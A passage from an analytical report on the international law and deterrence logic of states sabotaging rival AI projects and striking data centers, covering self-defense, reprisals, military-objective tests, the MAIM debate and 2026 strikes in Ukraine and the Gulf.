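| Netherlands (2019) | Sees no international consensus on cases without deaths or physical damage | Probably not |
| Singapore (2021) | Possibly a long outage of critical infrastructure, even without physical damage | Probably not |

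A spoiled training run causes no deaths or physical damage. France's position gives A the most room to justify force, but its examples include a cyberattack that paralyzes large parts of a country, and the loss of one company's model is far less severe.

A would have a better case if B's malware had burned out the chips. The Tallinn experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but were divided over whether it was also an armed attack. A could also point to a series of cyberattacks, since NATO's members declared in 2021 that malicious cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack.

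### Self-defense or reprisal?

Even after an armed attack, A may use only the force that is necessary and proportionate to defend itself. In the Nicaragua case, the American measures began months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' main offensive, so the court found them unnecessary. A would often have the same problem, because the attack would be over by the time A had discovered the sabotage and identified B.

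Force used as punishment after an attack is over is an armed reprisal, which is unlawful in peacetime. The Security Council condemned reprisals in 1964, after British aircraft attacked a fort at Harib in Yemen. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states have a duty to refrain from them.

Governments don't always obey this rule. In June 1993 the United States fired 23 cruise missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters, two months after a failed plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush. It called the strike self-defense, and the Security Council did not condemn it. A would probably also claim self-defense, arguing that B was about to strike again. That argument would be more believable if A's engineers were still finding B's malware in their systems.

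The ICJ's Oil Platforms judgment of 2003 is the closest precedent for a strike on a data center, because the targets were industrial. In 1987 and 1988 American forces destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The court found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either incident. It also doubted that the platforms were necessary targets, because the United States had never complained to Iran about their alleged use in attacks on ships. The second strike was part of a larger operation against Iran's navy, and the court found that operation disproportionate to a single mine that had killed nobody.

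Iran still lost its claim, because the case depended on a commercial treaty that the strikes had not breached. Some judges thought the court should therefore have said less about self-defense. But the court's reasoning makes retaliation in kind hard to justify. A would have to show how striking B's data center would protect A from further attacks, and A's loss of a similar asset would be irrelevant. A might have a case if B's hackers were working from that data center, but almost none if B only used it to train a rival model.

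Fear of what a rival's model might do is also a poor legal justification for a strike. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it feared would produce weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Defenders of preventive strikes argue that waiting is too dangerous when a rival may soon have a decisive weapon. Few governments accept that argument, and it would be harder to make about an AI system whose abilities nobody yet knows.

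### When is a data center a military objective?

Once states are fighting, they may deliberately strike only military objectives. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines these as objects that make an effective contribution to military action through their nature, location, use or intended future use. Destroying, capturing or disabling the object must also offer a definite military advantage at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the treaty, but customary law binds them to the same definition.

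An attacker must assess each object separately. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that an attacker can't declare an entire sector or network a military objective. Ukraine may target a particular Yandex building if that building qualifies as a military objective, but it may not treat Yandex as a whole as a lawful target.

A data center clearly contributes to military action if it processes military intelligence or runs AI for military operations, but not if it only stores personnel records for park rangers. Just Security notes that a data center does not qualify as a military objective just because a military model was once trained there. An attacker would need evidence that the enemy was still using the site for military work or planned to do so.

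Lawyers disagree about how strong the evidence of future military use must be. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at West Point, argues that a contract for military use can be enough, and that exceptionally powerful computers may qualify as targets because an army could use them for battlefield simulations. On this broad view, many frontier training clusters could become targets before any army had used them.

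Under Just Security's stricter test, the evidence must be reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object militarily, and a mere capacity for conversion is not enough. This view is more convincing because almost any large AI cluster could run military software, so a test based on capacity alone would leave very few of them protected.

Backups make the second condition harder to apply. The Lieber Institute suggests that destroying a server may not give the required advantage if the same information exists elsewhere. According to Just Security, it still gives a definite but limited advantage. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), maintains that backups should not affect the assessment at all. An AI company therefore can't count on gaining legal protection by keeping copies of its weights in several countries.

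### Buildings that serve soldiers and civilians

Most lawyers treat an entire building as a military objective once the armed forces use part of it, even if most of its customers are civilians. Separate buildings on the same campus need separate assessments.

The attack must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel don't count damage to civilian servers inside a building that is a military objective, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does. The American view would therefore make it easier for an enemy to justify striking an American data center that also served the Pentagon.

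The effects of an outage are even harder to count. An attacker must take into account the loss of a critical hospital service if patients are likely to die. It generally doesn't have to count people losing access to a banking app, unless that leads to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of service counts if it causes no physical harm. The attacker has to consider only foreseeable effects, and outsiders rarely know which services a particular data center hosts.

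Attackers must also take feasible precautions. In the ICRC's view, this could mean disabling specific servers with a cyber operation instead of firing a missile, if the result would be the same. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, doubt that physical attacks on shared data centers can be lawful, because a drone can't distinguish the military servers from the civilian ones.

A data center's staff remain civilians, so an attacker must take their likely deaths into account. They could lose their protection while directly taking part in hostilities, but UNIDIR leaves open whether running a data center for both an army and civilian customers would ever count as direct participation.

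Defenders also have a duty to keep military work separate from civilian services where feasible. South Korea built a separate data center for its armed forces, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Amazon makes portable data centers for the US Defense Department that can run separately from Amazon's commercial sites. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in a war. But a government's failure to separate military work from civilian services doesn't release the attacker from its own obligations.

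### May an army erase data that it may not burn?

The ban on attacking civilian objects clearly covers servers, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers data. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data are not an object, because people can't see or touch them. Israel and Denmark largely agree. France holds that civilian data such as bank and medical records have the same protection as civilian objects. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes a related disagreement about whether an operation that only alters data is an "attack".

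The answer could matter more to an AI company than the protection of its buildings. On the narrower view, an enemy at war could erase a civilian model's weights without breaking this rule, as long as the operation caused no physical harm and left the computers working, while smashing the same computers would be unlawful. That distinction is hard to defend when the weights may have cost far more to produce than the drives that hold them.

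### Is paying for the war enough?

The United States also claims a right to attack objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight. The usual example is oil exported to pay for a war. Most states reject this claim. Just Security argues that the link between revenue and military action is too weak, since almost any productive business could be said to sustain a war effort.

The American interpretation could expose American AI companies to attack. They earn and pay large sums, so Iran could at least try to argue that they sustain the war. On the majority view, by contrast, economic damage isn't a military advantage, so the economic crisis that Rezaei threatened would not justify striking data centers. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Power Infrastructure under International Humanitarian Law* warned that malevolent states would exploit the war-sustaining argument, and that Russia already appeared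 to be doing so in Ukraine.

### The Amazon sites

Iran's strongest argument was that the American military relies on Amazon's cloud. Amazon is one of four companies with a large Defense Department cloud contract. Distance also slows responses from AI systems, so an army fighting in the Gulf might prefer computers nearby. If the American military was using the damaged sites in this way, they were probably military objectives.

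There is no public evidence that Amazon's data center in Bahrain was being used for military purposes. Just Security notes that Amazon's contract with the American military does not prove it was, and that American rules normally require contractors to store military data in the United States or on military premises. Iran said it wanted to find out what the site did, which weakens its case because an attacker must establish a target's status before striking. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

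Moffet and Travers conclude that the strikes were likely war crimes. According to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), military AI work could make a data center a target, but the public record doesn't show that these strikes were lawful. Just Security reaches no final verdict because so many facts are missing. Iran has not justified the strikes, based on what is publicly known.

### Kyiv and Yandex

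Russia had a better legal argument in Kyiv than Iran had in the Gulf. Russia's Defense Ministry named military users, and Ukraine's army may well have relied on some of the sites. The Lieber Institute, writing about power plants, accepted that any military reliance on infrastructure can make it a military objective if attacking it also helps the attacker.

The ministry has not published enough evidence to judge its claims site by site. Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026) reports that the ministry gave the same reason for striking four data centers, that they served the armed forces. This does not show what each one did. At least two of the earlier targets were in office buildings, where an attacker should expect civilians. Ukraine's best reply was that people needed the internet for warnings of incoming missiles. Losing those warnings could foreseeably get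 people killed, so Russia had to take that harm into account.

Ukraine's defenders argue that its campaign meets the legal test and Russia's doesn't. Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way* made this case before the Yandex strikes. The argument was easier to make about the online retailer Wildberries than about Yandex. After drones killed eight workers at two Wildberries warehouses in July, President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drone production. If so, the warehouses were probably military objectives.

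Zelensky justified the first Yandex strike as a response in kind, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Ukraine's strongest legal argument would instead be that Yandex's cloud or supercomputers were helping Russia's armed forces, or soon would be. That is plausible, and Ukraine may have secret evidence of it. But the supercomputers' power alone would make them a target only on the broad view of future use, and the Sasovo data center can't become a target just because it is beside a sanctioned factory.

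The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* warns that justifying a campaign of 21 strikes by a company's character and its importance to the state's finances encourages people to treat the whole company as a target. The same could happen with Yandex, whose sites Ukraine hit four times in nine days.

### Why "they hit ours first" isn't enough

An enemy's attack on one building is not evidence of how its own army uses another. Ukraine could attack Yandex's data center if it was serving Russia's armed forces, whether or not Russia had struck Kyiv's data centers. If it was purely civilian, Russia's strikes did not make it a military target.

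After an explosion damaged the Kerch Strait bridge to Crimea in October 2022, Russia bombarded Ukrainian cities in retaliation. President Putin said that leaving such acts unanswered was "simply impossible." The Lieber Institute's *The Kerch Strait Bridge Attack, Retaliation, and International Law* concluded that the attack on the bridge was lawful but that much of Russia's response was not.

The United States and Israel may also have retaliated in kind. Moffet and Travers report that the two countries bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, and describe the bombing as a response to the Amazon strikes. They found too little information to judge whether it was legal. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites reports that one of the sites had links to the Revolutionary Guards. If the Guards were using that site for military work, it could have been a lawful target for that reason,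 but not because of the damage to Amazon.

The law of war has a narrow doctrine, belligerent reprisal, that resembles retaliation in kind. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state at war commits to make its enemy stop its own violations. It must be a last resort, proportionate and authorized at a high level, and it must end once the enemy complies. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilian objects. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol, so neither can use this doctrine to justify striking a civilian data center.

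The ban is less certain for states outside the treaty, such as the United States, which does not accept that customary law forbids all such reprisals. Britain joined but reserved a limited right to them. China is also a party, but the treaty wouldn't normally bind it in a war with the United States. In such a war, either government might therefore argue that it could strike a civilian data center to stop unlawful attacks on its own data centers. But peacetime sabotage of a training run doesn't break the law of war, so it could not justify a belligerent reprisal.

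## Does the threat of retaliation in kind prevent sabotage?

Retaliation in kind is probably a weak deterrent to covert sabotage of an AI project. It may do more to prevent an open attack, though fear of a wider war would be the main deterrent there. No public record shows a government abandoning a plan to sabotage a rival's AI because it feared for its own data centers, so this assessment rests on theory, studies of hacking between rival states, and two current wars.

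Most of the published argument is about the threat of sabotage, not the threat of retaliation for it. Under MAIM, state B would threaten to sabotage state A's project in order to stop it. A might threaten to strike B's AI assets in response. A's threat fails if B sabotages the project anyway, but if it deters B, B leaves the project alone and MAIM fails. So a critic who calls MAIM unworkable because B would fear retaliation is also claiming that the threat of retaliation deters sabotage.

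### What each threat needs

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM falls short of them. Abecassis considered only the threat to sabotage, so the last column below applies the same conditions to retaliation in kind.

| Condition | B threatens to sabotage A's project | A threatens to retaliate in kind |
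|---|---|---|
| The unwanted act always crosses the line | Doubtful, because AI improves gradually | Yes, because the line is sabotage itself |
| The threatening state can see the line being crossed | Hard | Easy for a missile, hard for a corrupted training run |
| It can explain the line clearly | Hard | Fairly easy |
| It can carry out the threat | Probably enough to delay, not to stop | Uncertain, and it must first identify B |
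| It is willing to | Doubtful, given the risk of war | Doubtful if nobody died |
| The harm outweighs the gain | Doubtful if the prize is dominance | Usually not, if the reply only equals the attack |
| The other side weighs costs and benefits | Probably | Probably |

A's red line is much clearer than B's, because A only has to object to sabotage, while B has to decide how much AI progress is too much.

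Abecassis also distinguishes denial, which makes an unwanted act less likely to succeed, from punishment, which harms whoever commits the act even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, while retaliation in kind is mostly punishment, which strategists often consider less stable and more likely to escalate.

### Fear of a severe response

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that China would dare to sabotage an American project. They read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on a data center would be riskier still. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

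Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state sabotaging a bid for total dominance is defending itself. They expect governments to come to accept this, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments might accept it when everyone recognizes the sabotaged project as a bid for dominance, but the argument would do little to calm a government whose leading commercial laboratory had just lost its main training run.

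To show that vague threats can deter, they note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to devastating cyberattacks on infrastructure, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This example also helps their critics, because the generals were threatening to punish sabotage. If that threat protects the grid, a similar one might protect an AI project from the sabotage that MAIM relies on. The example is weak evidence either way, because a rival at peace with the United States has had little to gain from causing a national blackout.

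In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a rough estimate of 70% for the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

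Multiplying the same figures gives a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down, which is when retaliation would be most likely. These are one researcher's guesses, but that researcher takes the fear of escalation seriously and still thinks China would more likely than not attack if it expected to lose everything.

Wildeford and Delaney also describe an alternative for Washington: commit in advance to "massive retaliation" and hide and protect its projects. They call this risky, and it goes beyond retaliation in kind. A threat to disable one data center in return is believable, but unless an equal reply is certain, the saboteur can expect to gain more than it loses. Massive retaliation would outweigh almost any gain, but the saboteur may not believe that its victim would start a war over a failed training run.

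### How much AI progress is too much?

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could approach superintelligence so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Mazarr warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each side would watch the other's laboratories so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." He had given the same warning in an earlier RAND essay with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller.

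Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a line, the fully automated research they call an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that a recursion might happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They add that deterrence doesn't need an exact line, because governments can keep talking and mild sabotage can serve as a warning.

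The reply is more convincing on vagueness than on visibility. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, worries that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this makes conflict more likely, but they consider it a danger of any race to superintelligence and want inspections. Abecassis finds the argument for inspections circular, because B would use the threat of sabotage to demand them but would need them to know when to carry out the threat.

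Barnett and Scher also point out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the projects and damage them. By the estimates given earlier, the leading Western companies may be at roughly that level now, but a company that reached SL5 would keep rival governments out.

Using mild sabotage as a warning is also risky if A's policy is to retaliate in kind. B might corrupt a small experiment to tell A to slow down, and A might disable a small cluster in return. If B then carries out a more damaging attack, A can't tell whether B is enforcing a limit or taking revenge.

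### When one side expects to win

Rehman and colleagues, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state would lose about as much by halting its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so a state that wants superintelligence might as well carry on and see whether anyone attacks. Mazarr adds that the state might finish first and then be able to prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful because it would push the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. They add that a rival that refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and they doubt that any state facing such a response would continue regardless of the consequences. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a rival down, but they accept that some rivals might not stop.

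The threat of retaliation in kind is also weak against a desperate saboteur. If B expects A to dominate it within a year, B's own data centers are of little use to it, so threatening them won't deter B much. A country with hardly any AI has even less to lose. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete. The threat can only deter a state that owns valuable AI assets and expects to keep needing them.

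RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, played once, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage. Repeating the game made the rivalry in the model less stable, although repetition often makes cooperation easier in such games because each side can punish the other later. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes also made the rivalry less stable.

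A small repeated game illustrates one reason why punishment may fail. Suppose each state gets 3 points a year while both hold back and 2 while both sabotage, and a state that sabotages alone gets 4 for that year. Sabotage then gains B one point now. If A retaliates and the two go on sabotaging each other, B loses one point in every later year. Let p be the chance that A retaliates, and δ the chance each year that the race continues for another year without a winner. B does better to hold back if:

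p × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

If retaliation is certain, A's threat deters B only if δ is at least 50%. With the 28% chance of retaliation from the earlier example, δ must be at least 78%, so the threat no longer deters B once B sees more than about a 22% chance that the race will end within a year. The points are invented, and the game leaves out the possibility that sabotage decides who wins, which would tempt B even more.

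### Making sabotage less rewarding

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. In Mazarr's view, nuclear peace came from each side's certainty that the other could still strike back after an attack, not from a standing threat to attack first. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and each to disperse and protect its own and keep many ways to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

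In the earlier lead sum, resilience reduces a, the delay that B's sabotage causes. B then gains less whether or not A identifies B as the saboteur, so resilience is a better answer to covert sabotage than any threat of punishment.

Rapid growth in computing already provides some resilience. Suppose A's stock of chips doubles every year and an attack destroys half of it. If deliveries continue on schedule and A has somewhere to put the new chips, A is back to its old level in about seven months. It reaches twice that level only about four months later than it would have without the attack. B would have to keep attacking to cause a much longer delay, and A would face the same limit if it retaliated.

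Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secret, heavily protected race would lead to panic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how better security could stop hackers and insiders and leave a frightened rival with only missiles, which it may fire at a data center because it wrongly believes the most advanced model is training there. Backups and spare chips are less alarming than a hidden site inside a mountain, but they too reduce B's ability to stop a project it fears.

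### What do rival states do after a cyberattack?

*Cyber Strategy* (2018), by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, covers 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Only 11 won a concession. Victims that responded in kind usually kept the response limited.

Erica and Shawn Lonergan reach a similar conclusion in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), which relies mainly on case studies of the United States and its rivals. They argue that cyberattacks are poor tools for escalation because they take a long time to prepare and have uncertain, usually modest effects. Secrecy also lets a victim hold back without looking weak.

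Ordinary Americans seem to share this restraint. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks with comparable effects but varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against cyberattacks.

Schneider also studied war games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016. Players were generally reluctant to launch cyberattacks before conventional fighting began, and they did not treat cyberattacks as a reason to start it. The players' indecision in the CSIS games described earlier is consistent with these findings.

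This restraint helps keep the peace, but it weakens deterrence because B, if it has read these studies, will expect A to do little about a corrupted training run.

Exercises about AI are even less encouraging. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop games about the race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The prospect of losing their own progress evidently didn't deter them. MIRI's essay calls the games a limited sample, and players risk nothing real by sabotaging each other.

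### Do these findings apply to AI projects?

These findings probably apply to a limited, deniable attack on one training run in peacetime, which would resemble the operations that Valeriano and colleagues counted. They are a much poorer guide to sabotage that the victim believes will decide who dominates the world, because nothing in the data had stakes that high.

The data also don't show why most of the attacks were small. Governments may have held back because they feared the response to a larger attack, in which case deterrence did prevent larger attacks. Or they may have lacked the means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there have been few very damaging cyberattacks even in wars involving leading cyber powers, and suggest that severe, well-aimed damage is difficult to cause. AI models that can break into carefully secured networks without human help could make it easier, so if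 difficulty is what limited past attacks, future ones may be larger.

Researchers can also count only the operations that become public. If a state secretly ruined a rival's experiment and the rival secretly did the same in return, no dataset would include either operation.

The survey experiments measured what citizens would support, but a handful of officials would decide how to respond to sabotage, perhaps without telling the public that it had happened. And if respondents are more tolerant of cyberattacks than of bombs, their answers give little reason to expect restraint after a missile strike.

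### Reading the 2026 strikes

Neither Ukraine's threat to retaliate against Russian data centers nor the retaliation itself stopped Russia from striking data centers in Kyiv. If Ukraine did pause its own strikes after October 18, it probably wasn't out of fear of Russian retaliation, because Russia did not pause its strikes.

The war with Iran is a similar but less certain example. Moffet and Travers believe the bombing of two Tehran data centers in March was a response to the attacks on Amazon. If so, it did not keep Amazon from losing another zone in Bahrain in April. But outsiders know too little about why either side chose these targets to draw a firm conclusion.

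Iran has apparently not struck Stargate UAE, although it published what it said was the site's location. It may have feared American retaliation, doubted that its drones would get through, or saved the threat for later. The effect of Rezaei's warnings about AI data centers is just as hard to assess. If the United States never returns to full-scale bombing, the threat to those sites may be part of the reason, along with the cost of the war and the danger to American troops.

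We can't tell from two wars whether retaliation in kind deters sabotage. Strikes on data centers mostly show where deterrence failed, because no strike happens when a threat works. The governments in these wars were also already bombing each other, so one more target added little to the danger they faced. China and the United States would risk far more by attacking each other's data centers, mostly from the war that might follow rather than from the loss of the buildings.

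The lack of a publicly confirmed case of sabotage would fit successful deterrence, but also, equally well, a race that isn't yet urgent or sabotage that has stayed secret. To tell these explanations apart, historians would need records of a government that had the means to sabotage a project and wanted to, but decided against it because of what it stood to lose.
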